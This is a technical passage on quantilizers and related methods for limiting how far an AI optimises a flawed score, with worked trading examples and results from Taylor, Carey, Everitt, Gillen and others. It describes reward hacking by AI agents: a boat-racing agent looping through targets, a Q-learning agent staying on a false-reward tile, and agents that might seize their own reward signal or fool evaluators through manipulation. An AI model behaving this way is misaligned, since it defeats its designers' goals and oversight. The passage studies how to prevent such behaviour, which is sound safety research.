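The designers don't need a list of all the probabilities if they can sample from the reference distribution. They can draw 10,000 actions, score them and choose at random among the best 100, which is roughly a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranks recorded demonstrations by score and trains an imitator on the top fraction. Both methods need more samples as *q* shrinks. With a *q* of one in a million, the designers need several million samples to keep even a few actions.

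Training a model to quantilize directly is harder, because the designers can't compute the hidden costs it should guard against. One of the people behind a rival proposal for risk-averse AIs called it an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. One untested idea is to train two systems against each other. The first takes actions, and the second bets, at fixed odds, that a given action came from the AI rather than the human. The second gains whenever it finds a kind of action that the AI takes much more often than the human does.

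### At most 1/*q* times the human's hidden cost

Write *p*(*a*) for the human's probability of taking action *a*, *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's, and *h*(*a*) for the action's hidden cost, and assume for now that hidden costs are never negative. A discarded action has a *Q*(*a*) of zero, a fully kept one has *p*(*a*)/*q*, and the one at the cutoff has something in between. So no action has a density ratio above 1/*q*, and therefore

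$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[h]$$

A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of human actions causes at most 10 times the human's expected hidden harm, and one that keeps the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

Suppose a human causes some disaster once in 10,000 actions. With a *q* of 0.1, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 1,000 actions. With a *q* of 0.001 the limit rises to once in 10, and with a *q* of 0.0001 the quantilizer could cause the disaster every time. These limits are per action, so a program that trades a thousand times as often as a person could cause a thousand times as many disasters even with a *q* of 1.

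The proof uses only the human's average hidden cost, so it holds no matter which actions that cost comes from. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very probably fine, even if nobody has inspected it. But someone who picks the most extreme apple by some flawed measure might get the rotten one.

How close the quantilizer comes to the bound depends on whether the harmful actions score well. If a trader loses a fortune by typing an extra zero, that action scores badly, so the quantilizer discards it and is safer than the human in that respect. Fake orders score well, so the quantilizer keeps them and multiplies their probability by the full 1/*q*. In the five-option example, all the serious hidden harm is in the two highest-scoring options. If we ignore the small hidden benefits of two other options, the human's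 average hidden harm is 0.0227, and a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 has exactly ten times that, 0.227.

The bound is also relevant to an old objection to *satisficing* agents, which settle for a good enough result. Such an agent might build a maximiser to do its work, since the result would certainly be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing control to a maximiser is very unlikely under the reference distribution. That seems right for a quantilizer based on nurses or lawyers. But programmers write optimisation software all the time, so delegation would be quite ordinary for a quantilizer based on them. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds other agents.

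### No other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that no other rule gets a higher expected proxy utility than the quantilizer while guaranteeing that the expected hidden cost stays within 1/*q* times the human's, whatever the hidden costs are.

The proof first shows that any rule meeting this condition must cap every density ratio at 1/*q*. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and the human fakes orders 0.5% of the time. The cap then allows the rule to fake orders at most 5% of the time, but suppose it does so 8% of the time. The hidden costs could be 200 for fake orders and zero for everything else. The human's average is then 0.005 × 200, or 1, while the rule's is 0.08 × 200, or 16, which is more than ten times as much. The same construction works for any action above the cap.

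A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible without exceeding any cap. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next-highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

A rule that always picks a single action usually does badly by this standard, because its density ratio for that action is 1 divided by the human's probability of taking it. The ratio is small if the action is common. For example, if the human buys the index fund 30% of the time, always buying it gives a ratio of only 3.3. But real choices usually have many more options. A trader deciding how much to stake could pick any of millions of amounts, so each exact amount has a tiny probability and the ratio is huge. On a continuous scale, each amount has probability zero, so the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

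A natural and seemingly cautious way to combine a score with imitation is to add a bonus for human-like actions and maximise the total. Carey points out that such an agent still ends up on one action, so its worst case is unlimited. The published methods for mixing imitation with reinforcement learning that Carey reviewed were all variations on this weighted sum, but their designers had other purposes and weren't trying to protect against a faulty score.

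*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows a similar weakness in an agent that seems much more sensible than a maximiser. In the paper's model, some states display a false reward. The agent knows this and treats the displayed reward only as evidence about the true one. But it can't tell which states display a false reward, so it works out which displayed value is the best sign of a high true reward and stays in a state that displays it. If that state's displayed reward is false, the agent does as badly as one that maximises the displayed reward. Both can end up with nearly the worst result possible.

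Choosing at random protects against this, just as shuffling a list protects a sorting program from an order that would make it slow. Everitt and colleagues admit that randomness would not help if false rewards were scattered at random. It helps because false rewards tend to be where a reward-seeking agent would go.

One can object that the theorem assumes an absurdly powerful adversary, who can make a stake of £1,000.01 catastrophic while £1,000.00 is harmless. If hidden costs vary smoothly, an agent that always stakes £1,000.01 has about the same hidden cost as people who stake roughly that much, and the infinite ratio is misleading. One could instead guard only against cost functions that a computer could learn efficiently, which would also give designers something to train against. The quantilizer would then lose some of its advantage over simpler rules, but designers would have to know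 something about how hidden costs vary, which the original theorem doesn't require.

### When hidden surprises can be good

So far the proxy utility could be too high but not too low. Carey's *robust reward problem* allows both. True utility is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer writes down, and an implicit reward, which the agent never sees. The implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, and it can be positive or negative. Carey assumes only that the human's average hidden cost is at most some number *k*. The idea is that a good teacher can leave something out of the instructions as long as the teacher's own behaviour demonstrates it. For instance, a firm may never tell the AI not to fake orders, but its traders hardly ever fake them.

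Carey then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed true utility. The answer depends on how large the surprises can be.

| What the hidden surprises can be | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score − *k*/*q* |
| Bad by at most *c*, good without limit | Maximising or imitating, whichever guarantee is higher | Highest score − *c*, or human's average score − *k* |
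| Good or bad without limit | Imitating | Human's average score − *k* |

The first row is Taylor's original setting, where imitating counts as quantilizing with a *q* of 1. Carey extends it to allow hidden benefits of up to some amount *b*, which lowers the guarantee by a further (1 − *q*)*b*/*q*. Suppose *k* is 1, *q* is 0.1 and *b* is 2. If all of the human behaviour that the quantilizer discards has a hidden benefit of 2, the tenth it keeps can have an average hidden harm of 28, because 0.1 × 28 − 0.9 × 2 = 1. Without the hidden benefits, the limit would be 10.

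In the second row, no action can have a hidden cost above *c*. If *c* is small, as it is for an AI that recommends films and can do little worse than waste someone's evening, the AI may as well take the highest-scoring action and accept the risk. If *c* is large, copying the human has the better guarantee. Quantilizing with a *q* below 1 is never the best choice here, because the actions it discards might have large hidden benefits. Those benefits can keep the human's average hidden cost at *k* even when every action the quantilizer keeps has a hidden cost of *c*. The quantilizer's worst loss is then as large as the maximiser's, but its score is lower.

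In the last row, there is no limit to how much even a mild quantilizer can lose. Suppose an investor divides her money equally between two kinds of company. One kind does 1,000 units of good and the other does 1,000 units of harm, and neither effect shows up in her account balance. Her average hidden cost is zero, so her demonstrations are perfect by Carey's measure. If the harmful companies are slightly more profitable, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.5 invests only in them and does 1,000 units of harm every time. The same reasoning holds if both amounts are a million instead of 1,000.

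The problem is that good and bad surprises can cancel out. The 1/*q* bound holds again if the designers know that the average *size* of the error, counting overestimates and underestimates alike, is at most *k*. In the investor's case that average is 1,000, so the designers can correctly tell that quantilizing could be a disaster. But this condition is much stronger than Carey's, because it requires people's ordinary actions to have no large hidden effects, while Carey's only requires those effects to balance.

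Ordinary human actions may well have large effects. MIRI lists this among the method's known weaknesses, because quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Almost anything a person does has some distant consequences, and a sufficiently intelligent system might be able to predict which actions will turn out very well and which very badly. The last row of the table, where plain imitation is the best choice, probably applies to a general-purpose agent acting freely in the world.

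Still, the investor loses only because her harmful companies are also the profitable ones. If hidden costs were unrelated to the score, discarding low-scoring actions would remove good and bad ones in equal proportion and leave the average hidden cost unchanged. Actual results may therefore be better than the unlimited worst case. In Carey's experiments with simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than maximisers even where they had no guarantee.

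Quantilizing is most promising for narrow tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. The human demonstrations must show whatever the score leaves out, and they shouldn't depend on rare, enormous benefits that the score misses, since the quantilizer might discard those. Good human work also has to score noticeably higher than ordinary human work. Otherwise, departing from imitation adds risk and gains almost nothing.

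### How small to make *q*

A smaller *q* raises both the average score and the limit on hidden cost. It can raise or lower true utility, as the five trading options show. In the last column, the fake orders again have a true utility of −100, the value used for a market crash.

| *q* | Chance of fake orders | Average proxy utility | Average true utility | Average true utility if fake orders cause a crash |
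|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.38 |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.83 | 0.79 | −1.71 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.69 | −4.32 |
| 0.04 | 12.5% | 0.93 | 0.36 | −12.15 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | −100 |

If fake orders are merely bad value, the best *q* is 0.2. This removes the two dull options and keeps all of the good option's probability, so the average is 0.79. Drawing eight options and taking the highest-scoring one averages only 0.68.

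The other rows show what happens when *q* is too high or too low. At 0.5, the quantilizer is safe enough but usually picks a mediocre option. At 0.04, every action it can choose has a serious hidden downside. The range of workable values between these may be wide or almost nonexistent, depending on how many good actions score well without exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Some proxies are so bad that no choice of *q* will work. Suppose a company scores its support staff by how quickly they end calls, and the fastest way to end a call is to hang up. The top tenth of calls by that score are mostly hang-ups, and so are the top hundredth. A quantilizer works only if a good number of high-scoring actions do little hidden harm. If the only way to score high is to do a lot of hidden harm, the designers have to write a better score.

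In the last column, where a crash is among the options, every reduction in *q* makes the result worse, and even imitation loses on average. Leaving the money in cash is worth zero, so it is the right choice. The designers should therefore let the agent do nothing, and tell it to act only when the guaranteed true utility of acting is higher than that of doing nothing.

They can calculate this guarantee without knowing which options are harmful. A reply to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* describes quantilizing as maximising a lower bound on the expected true utility. If hidden surprises are only bad and average *k* under human behaviour, that lower bound is

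$$G(q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{proxy utility}] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Increasing *q* a little lets in some actions with slightly lower scores. *G* rises if their scores are above its current value and falls if they are below it, as an average does when new values are added. So the best lower cutoff is where the worst action kept has a score equal to the guaranteed value, *G*.

With a *k* of 0.0227, the best *q* for the five options is 0.2, and *G* is 0.71. The three options this keeps score 0.80 or more, and it rightly excludes the index fund, which scores 0.45. If the designers thought *k* was 0.1, they would choose a *q* of 0.5, with a guarantee of 0.40. In the version with the crash, *k* is 0.52 and *G* is negative for every *q*, so the agent should hold cash. In this small example, *k* is all the designers need to know about the hidden costs to find the right setting.

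*Embedded Agency* describes a simpler method. The designers choose the largest average overestimate they can accept, *r*, and set *q* to *k*/*r*. If *k* is 0.0227 and *r* is 0.1, *q* is about 0.23. This controls the risk but doesn't account for how much the stricter selection gains.

Either way, the designers have to know *k*, which by definition measures what the score leaves out. Somebody has to examine a sample of human actions in detail and judge how good they really were. That works for common, modest harms, but rare disasters are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that people cause a disaster less than once in 10,000 acts, the designers need a record of about 30,000 independent acts without one. Even then, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 could cause a disaster as often as once in 100 acts. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need a record of about 300 million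 acts without a disaster.

The people in the records may also have been trying to raise the score themselves. Suppose a school hires at random from the 10% of teachers whose pupils get the highest test results. This is a reasonable plan if most teachers care about teaching and only a few drill their pupils on the test questions. If all of them drill their pupils as hard as they can, hiring from the top 10% mostly selects for drilling rather than good teaching. Records of financial traders may have the same problem, because their employers already pay them according to profit. Records of people who weren't paid by the score would be safer.

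### Keeping everything close to the top score

Another design sets the cutoff by score, regardless of how much human behaviour lies above it. The agent chooses at random among all actions that score within *n*% of the best available. In the five-option example, the best score is 1.00, so an *n* of 25 keeps everything above 0.75, which is the same three options that a *q* of 0.2 keeps. An *n* of 10 keeps only the borrowed bet and the fake orders.

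This design rarely lets in mediocre actions, since everything it keeps scores close to the best. It is more likely to be too restrictive, because a single extremely high score is enough to turn the agent into a maximiser. For example, there might be a sixth trading option, perhaps altering the bank's records, that scores 10 and that a human would take once in a million times. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.2 would choose it at most once in 200,000 times. The *n*% rule with an *n* of 25 would raise its cutoff to 7.5, discard the other five options and alter the records every time, giving that option a density ratio of a million.

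A capped goal would prevent that. Suppose the designers ask for one paperclip and assign a utility of 1 to making it, and nothing more for a second. They give the AI steel, equipment for melting and stretching it, and a pair of robot arms. No plan can have an expected utility above 1, so no outlier can raise the cutoff. The designers have good reason to think that a safe plan comes close to the cap, because they could make a paperclip with those tools themselves. If one safe plan exists, so do many small variations on it, and an AI that chooses at random among plans within a few per cent of the cap will probably choose one of them.

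Capping the utility wouldn't make a *maximiser* safe. It might go to extreme lengths to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example by guarding the paperclip against every conceivable accident. An agent that accepts anything within 5% of the cap gains nothing from those precautions, though it could still choose such a plan by chance. The design relies on people correctly predicting that some safe plan comes that close to the cap. That's easy for a paperclip, but for a new cancer drug nobody can point to such a plan, so the designers would be guessing.

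Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar rule that keeps every state with a displayed reward above a fixed threshold, and they derive the best threshold. Rewards run from 0 to 1, there are *N* states, and at most *m* of them display a false reward. They also assume that high rewards are plentiful: at least half the states have a reward of one half or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. With a threshold of δ, at least (1 − δ)*N* states survive. In the worst case *m* of these are worthless and the rest are worth exactly δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least

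$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

The agent's guaranteed average is highest when the threshold δ is 1 − √(*m*/*N*), where *m*/*N* is the fraction of states that are false. At that threshold, the guaranteed average is δ². If one state in a thousand is false, the best threshold is about 0.97, which guarantees an average of about 0.94. As false states become more common, the threshold should come down so that the honest states outnumber them.

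They tested the rule on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile displayed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the rule at three thresholds against Q-learning, a standard method for learning to maximise reward, and averaged the true reward over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
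|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning found the false tile and stayed on it. The threshold agents did far better, but their results varied widely between runs because any agent that picked the false tile also stayed there. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8, which was the worst of the three thresholds in two of the layouts. That isn't a fair test of the formula, since high rewards are scarce on this grid, where at least 20 of the 25 tiles are nearly worthless.

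It is also a weak test of thresholds. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should allow the same tiles and give average true rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three layouts. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With a single goal tile, the results fall well below the predicted value at the higher thresholds, which the threshold alone can't explain.

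A boat-racing video game provides a better case for the design. An AI learned to circle endlessly through the same few targets, which scored about 20% more than winning the race. As Everitt and colleagues observe, an agent willing to give up about 20% of the score could choose from many ways to win. The threshold works when cheating scores only slightly more than honest play. If the agent can seize control of its own reward signal, the gap is probably much larger, so an agent that accepts anything within 20% of the top score would choose only among ways of seizing control.

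### A setting that people will want to change

*Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introductory post on LessWrong, presents *q* as a setting to adjust to one's tolerance for risk. *Embedded Agency* describes this adjustability as a danger, because lowering *q* will appear to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

The five trading options show how this could happen. The average proxy utility rises at every step down the table of *q* values, from 0.30 to 1.00. An operator who looks only at the account balance sees five improvements in a row, although the last three reduce the true utility from 0.79 to 0.10.

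Experience wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose again that people cause a disaster once in 10,000 acts, and that the quantilizer causes disasters as often as its bound allows. With a *q* of 0.01, it causes one in every hundred acts on average, so it has about a 60% chance of getting through its first 50 acts without one. The operator might reasonably conclude that the setting is safe and reduce *q* to 0.001. The rate then rises to one in ten, and the chance of getting through another 50 acts without a disaster falls to about 0.5%.

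Each reduction in *q* is tempting because the extra harm is small or invisible at the time, and competition makes it more tempting. If one trading firm sets *q* at 0.1 and its rival sets it at 0.05, the rival will probably report higher profits, and the first firm will get no credit for avoiding a crash. Developers would therefore need some way to agree on how hard their systems may optimise, which the mathematics of quantilizers doesn't provide.

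Calculating *q* from *k* and *r* helps a little. An operator who wants a smaller *q* then has to argue that the hidden costs of people's actions are lower than the last audit found, or that the firm should accept more risk, and other people can check either claim. Sampling also discourages reductions, because halving *q* doubles the number of actions the system must draw and score. This extra computation matters less as computing gets cheaper, and a system that learns to generate high-scoring actions directly avoids it.

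## Removing the very highest-scoring options as well

A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of human actions can still pick the highest-scoring action, which is the one a maximiser would choose. An obvious fix is to remove the top 1% as well and pick at random from the actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The designers could also drop the randomness and have the agent always take the action at the 99th percentile, which ought to be very good without being extreme.

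*Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, an answer on the AI risk website AISafety.info, says that the cut would probably help, but that nobody can prove this without extra assumptions about the utility function or the reference distribution. The case for an upper cutoff therefore depends on whether designers have reason to believe those assumptions.

### The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile

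Removing the highest-scoring 1% of human behaviour from the top tenth leaves 9%, so the probability of each remaining action is divided by 0.09. Each is then about 11.1 times as likely as it was in human behaviour, compared with 10 times when the whole top tenth is kept. This makes the worst case slightly worse, because the same total probability is spread over fewer actions. Whether the expected hidden harm rises or falls depends on where the harmful actions are in the ranking.

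| Where the hidden cost is | Keeping the top 10% | Keeping the 90th to 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All in the top 1% | 10 times the human average | None |
| Evenly spread over the top 10% | 10 times | 10 times |
| All between the 90th and 99th percentile | 10 times | 11.1 times |

The possible gain from removing the top 1% of actions is much larger than the possible loss. Removing them lowers the average hidden harm whenever they do more hidden harm on average than the actions left in the band, which will usually be true if the score is least reliable at the top.

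The cut also lowers the average score, by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the loss is small: the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the band averages about 1.65. The loss is much larger if scores follow a Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large fortunes, with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5. The chance that a score exceeds *x* is then *x* to the power of −1.5. The top 10% average about 13.9 and the band only 8.3, because nearly half of the quantilizer's average comes from the top 1%.

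If a few investments really are worth 60 times an ordinary one, the cut removes most of what the agent could have achieved, but if their high scores are errors, it removes nothing of value. The designers need evidence other than the scores to tell which is true. If a task is so hard that only a very unusual action would accomplish it, an upper cutoff may remove that action as well.

The five trading options are a favourable case for removing the highest-scoring options. With a *q* of 0.1, the quantilizer places fake orders 5% of the time. Removing the top 1% of human behaviour eliminates the fake orders and some of the borrowed bets. The agent then buys sound companies two thirds of the time and bets borrowed money the rest. The average proxy utility barely changes, from 0.85 to 0.84, while the average true utility rises from 0.69 to 0.73. If fake orders cause a crash with a true utility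 of −100, the average true utility rises from −4.32 to 0.73.

This works only because the disastrous option has the highest score. Suppose the manipulator fakes just enough orders to look like a skilled trader, which scores 0.85. The borrowed bet now has the top score, 0.92, so the cut removes some of those bets and none of the fake orders. The chance of fake orders rises from 5% to 5.6%, and the average true utility in the version with the crash falls from −4.32 to −4.84. This case is plausible because fraudsters who want to avoid attention have good reason to aim for the 95th percentile.

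Always taking the 99th-percentile action is riskier than choosing from the band, because there is usually no useful bound on the hidden harm from a rule that settles on one action. It could still be a good rule if the designers knew more about how errors vary with the score.

### Why Taylor's guarantee keeps the top

Under Taylor's own assumptions, the band is never the best choice. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.09 has the same maximum density ratio as the band, 11.1, and therefore the same guarantee, but its average score is higher. In the bell-curve case it averages 1.80 standard deviations above the mean, compared with the band's 1.65, and in the Pareto case it averages 14.9, compared with 8.3. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that quantilizers with different values of *q* give all the best trade-offs between the score and the guaranteed hidden cost.

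To see why, we can imagine an adversary who decides which actions cause hidden harm, but must keep the human's average harm to at most *k*. For each unit of this allowance, the adversary can make the quantilizer do harm equal to the density ratio. That ratio is the same for every action the quantilizer fully keeps, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing an action that scores 1.00 over one that scores 0.80.

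This assumption gives no reason to be more suspicious of a very high score than of a fairly high one, so discarding the highest-scoring options looks like a pure loss. An argument for an upper cutoff has to supply such a reason.

### Letting the uncertainty vary

Gillen, who formerly worked on a team at MIRI, added the removal of the highest-scoring options in January 2023. In this version, the proxy gives each option a probability distribution, φ, over its possible true utility from 0 to 1, rather than a single number. The distribution can be narrow for familiar options and wide for strange ones. The options are whole policies, written π, and the reference distribution over them is γ.

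The designers start with a measure of how reliable φ is for ordinary human behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\gamma}\big[-\ln \phi(V(\pi)\mid\pi)\big] \le B$$

Here *V*(π) is the policy's true utility. The expression in the brackets is often called the surprise. It is small if φ gave the true value a high probability, and large if φ gave it a very low one. To estimate *B*, the designers can take human behaviour they didn't use to construct φ, judge carefully how good the results were, calculate the average surprise and add a margin for the limited sample. The margin may need to be large. In toy examples, Gillen used a *B* more than ten times the actual average, because provable limits on a model's error tend to be loose. For a program that reads handwritten digits, one such limit is about 16%, while the actual error is around 1.8%.

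Next, the designers ask how unreliable φ could become once the agent starts selecting. Let *p* be the agent's distribution over policies, and let 1/*q* be its largest density ratio. For a quantilizer this is the familiar *q*, but the definition covers other rules too. The argument that limits a quantilizer's hidden cost works for any quantity that is never negative. Surprise can be negative, because a probability density can be greater than 1, so Gillen adds a constant *C* that is just large enough to prevent this. The average surprise under the agent's own choices then satisfies

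$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[-\ln \phi(V(\pi)\mid\pi)\big] + C \;\le\; \frac{B+C}{q}$$

Many different utility functions satisfy this inequality. Call the set of them *G*(*p*). If *B* is right, the true utility function is in the set, but the agent can't tell which one it is. It therefore judges each distribution *p* by the worst utility function in the set, and chooses the *p* with the best worst case:

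$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \min_{V\in G(p)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}[V(\pi)]$$

This is a *maximin* policy. Stricter selection raises the score, but it also lowers *q*, which lets worse utility functions into the set. The balance between these effects determines how strict the agent should be. If φ becomes more reliable, *B* falls and the agent can safely select more strictly.

The adversary can now make φ badly wrong about a strange option, where φ is wide, while using up very little of its allowance. The same error about a familiar option, where φ is narrow, would cause a great deal of surprise and use up most of the allowance. The worst case therefore includes large errors on strange options, so the agent may do better to avoid those options even when their average score is the highest.

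A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 90% of human actions score 0.3, the next 9% score 0.7, and the top 1% score 0.9. The designers expect errors of around 0.05 in the two lower groups and around 0.5 in the top group. If errors follow a bell curve, surprise grows with the square of the ratio between the error and its expected size. We can therefore use that square as the measure of surprise and require it to average at most 1 over human behaviour.

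| | Average score | Guarantee under Taylor's assumption, *k* = 0.02 | Guarantee when uncertainty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Under Taylor's assumption, the designers should keep the top 1%. When uncertainty varies, the adversary can make the top group worthless and still have 97% of its allowance left for the others, so the band has the better guarantee. If the designers expected errors of 0.1 for the top group instead of 0.5, keeping it would again be slightly better, with a guarantee of 0.54. In Gillen's toy examples, too, the best policy was sometimes an ordinary quantilizer and sometimes one that cut off the upper end, where the utility estimates were too noisy.

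The derivation also answers an objection from critics of quantilizers, who argue that an agent searching for highly rated plans will find plans that fool whatever rates them, and that quantilizing doesn't obviously help. They ask what the reference distribution is and how anyone should choose the threshold. For example, if an AI tasked with making diamonds picks uniformly from all possible plans, there may be no threshold above which most of the plans produce real diamonds. Gillen replies that the reference distribution should be an imitator of humans, or at least a set of policies whose results people can evaluate, and that the threshold follows from how reliable the utility estimate is. He agrees that the method would struggle with a uniform distribution over plans, because useful plans would be so rare that finding one would take very strong selection, which only an extremely reliable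 estimate could justify.

That reply works for the threshold, but it relies heavily on *B*. A sample of 100 human actions has a 37% chance of including nothing from the top 1%. If φ is confident and wrong about exactly those actions, the measured surprise can still look excellent. Gillen hopes that uncertainty is easier to learn than human values. A simple rule such as "be less certain the further a situation is from the training data" might cover most of the dangerous cases without anyone having to list them. But the careful manipulator from the earlier example would look familiar, so the rule would not exclude him.

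Nearly every method of restraining an agent, including the ordinary KL penalty, is the best response to *some* set of possible errors. A proof that a rule is optimal therefore doesn't establish that real scores have the errors the rule guards against. Taylor's assumption leads to a quantilizer that keeps the highest-scoring options, while Gillen's can lead to one that removes them, and designers have to decide which assumption fits their score.

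Gillen's rule would also be hard to carry out. In the toy examples, a computer searched over the whole distribution, which is impossible for a language model's plans. One way to train a model towards the rule starts by writing *L*(π) for the weight that it gives each policy. For an ordinary quantilizer, *L* is 1 for policies it keeps and 0 for the rest. The distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}[\ln L(\pi)] - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\gamma)$$

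is exactly the reference distribution multiplied by *L* and renormalised. Developers already train models with objectives of this form. A weight of 0 would make the logarithm infinite, so they would have to replace the sharp cutoff with a steep slope. They would also need a quick way to calculate *L* for one plan at a time, and Gillen didn't have one. Gillen has since written that most of these early posts no longer represent Gillen's views on how difficult alignment is.

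### Correct beliefs instead of a cutoff

A worst-case guarantee is useful when the designers know little about the errors in the score, but they can do better if they know a lot. Later in 2023, Gillen and a team at AI Safety Camp, a remote research programme, studied what an agent would have to know for maximising to be the right choice.

Write *U* for an option's score, *V* for its true utility and *E* for the error, so that *U* = *V* + *E*. If the agent knows how true values and errors are distributed, and the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives the expected true value of an option with score *u*:

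$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u] = \frac{\int v\,p_V(v)\,p_E(u-v)\,dv}{\int p_V(v)\,p_E(u-v)\,dv}$$

The agent should calculate this for every available option and take the one with the highest result. This method needs no cutoff or randomness. If very high scores are mostly errors, the formula gives those options a low expected value and the agent avoids them. In effect, the agent computes the best percentile to aim for.

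The team worked out this curve for several toy cases. In one group, true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, but the heaviness of their tails varied. In most combinations, the expected true value kept rising with the score, so the agent should take the top option. The exceptions were the cases where the errors' tails were heavier than those of the true values and shrank no faster than exponentially.

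In another case, the errors followed bell curves whose width varied at random from option to option, while the true values were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The options with the highest expected true value had scores quite close to zero. A very high score almost certainly came from an option with a wide error, so it gave almost no information about the true value, and the expected value fell back towards the average of all options. The result was similar when the true values followed a bell curve.

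In the oddest case, which combined three sources of heavy-tailed error with different averages, the expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased. An agent with these errors should avoid some options in the middle of the range as well as those at the top, so a single upper cutoff would be the wrong rule.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why the tails matter so much. If true value and error both follow bell curves, very large amounts of either are so rare that an extremely high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of each. With heavy tails, one very large component is more likely than two moderate ones, so the score is either almost entirely value or almost entirely error. If the error has even a slightly heavier tail, error becomes the usual explanation as the score grows. Mild selection for high scores then raises the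 expected true value, but stronger selection brings it back down to where it started.

Thomas and Kwa give the precise conditions in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, and the team's toy results agree with these conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, reach the same general conclusion about the importance of tails. If values and errors are independent, selection at worst achieves nothing. If they aren't, Thomas and Kwa point out that an optimised plan can be worse than a random one, even when the evaluator is unbiased.

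Independence is a strong assumption. Thomas and Kwa expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so the size of a plan's effects and the error in evaluating it would be related. One reviewer of their work found independence implausible for the cases that worry people most. Smiling faces are normally a good sign that people are happy, but the connection disappears in a world that contains far more lifelike models of smiling people than actual people. Similarly, an evaluator's approval is no longer a good sign when the proposal is full of skilled manipulation. Both are cases of extremal Goodhart, and the errors don't behave like random noise.

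### How accurate the beliefs must be

Small mistakes about the tails can also change the best percentile a lot. In the earlier example, true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, so the best guess at an option's true value is half its score. Now suppose that a small share of the scores are unrelated to the true values and can fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and that options are available at every score.

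| Share of meaningless scores that the designers assume | Score the agent aims for | True value they expect | True value they get if the share is really 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 2.29 | 1.32 |
| 0.01% | 5.7 | 2.69 | 0.38 |

Designers who assume that one score in 10,000 is meaningless when the truth is one in 100 lose about four fifths of what they could have gained. All three assumptions imply almost the same thing about ordinary scores, which are the only ones the designers see often. To be 95% confident that the share of meaningless scores is below 1%, they would have to audit about 300 options without finding one, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Mistakes about the distribution of true values can matter just as much, and in the team's experience they were often more serious.

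This sensitivity is why the team didn't conclude that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem. An agent whose beliefs about its errors are estimates maximises an estimate of the expected true value, which is itself a proxy. The team tested this with two kinds of action. The scores of safe actions tracked their true values closely, while those of unsafe actions hardly tracked them. Many of the highest scores came from unsafe actions, so the expected true value fell there. An agent with perfect knowledge could have avoided the unsafe actions, but the agent with estimated beliefs still chose some of them. Adding beliefs about how wrong those beliefs are doesn't remove the problem, because the added beliefs are estimates too. The team still thought that Bayesian reasoning would reduce the damage, because it should leave a smaller gap between the estimate and the true value.

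Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdraws an earlier claim that Bayes' rule defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The usual proof assumes that the agent's starting beliefs are correct, or at least that one of the hypotheses it considers is exactly true. This is unlikely, because the world is much more complicated than any agent inside it can represent. An agent could repeatedly see its estimates turn out too high and still go on making the same mistake if none of its hypotheses explains why.

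For ordinary errors, Demski prefers *calibration*, which means adjusting estimates until they are right on average. If options with a score of 4 have repeatedly turned out to be worth 2, a calibrated agent lowers its estimate for the next one to 2, even if it can't explain the difference. This requires a track record, so it doesn't help with the scores that an upper cutoff removes, which are so high that the agent has hardly ever seen one.

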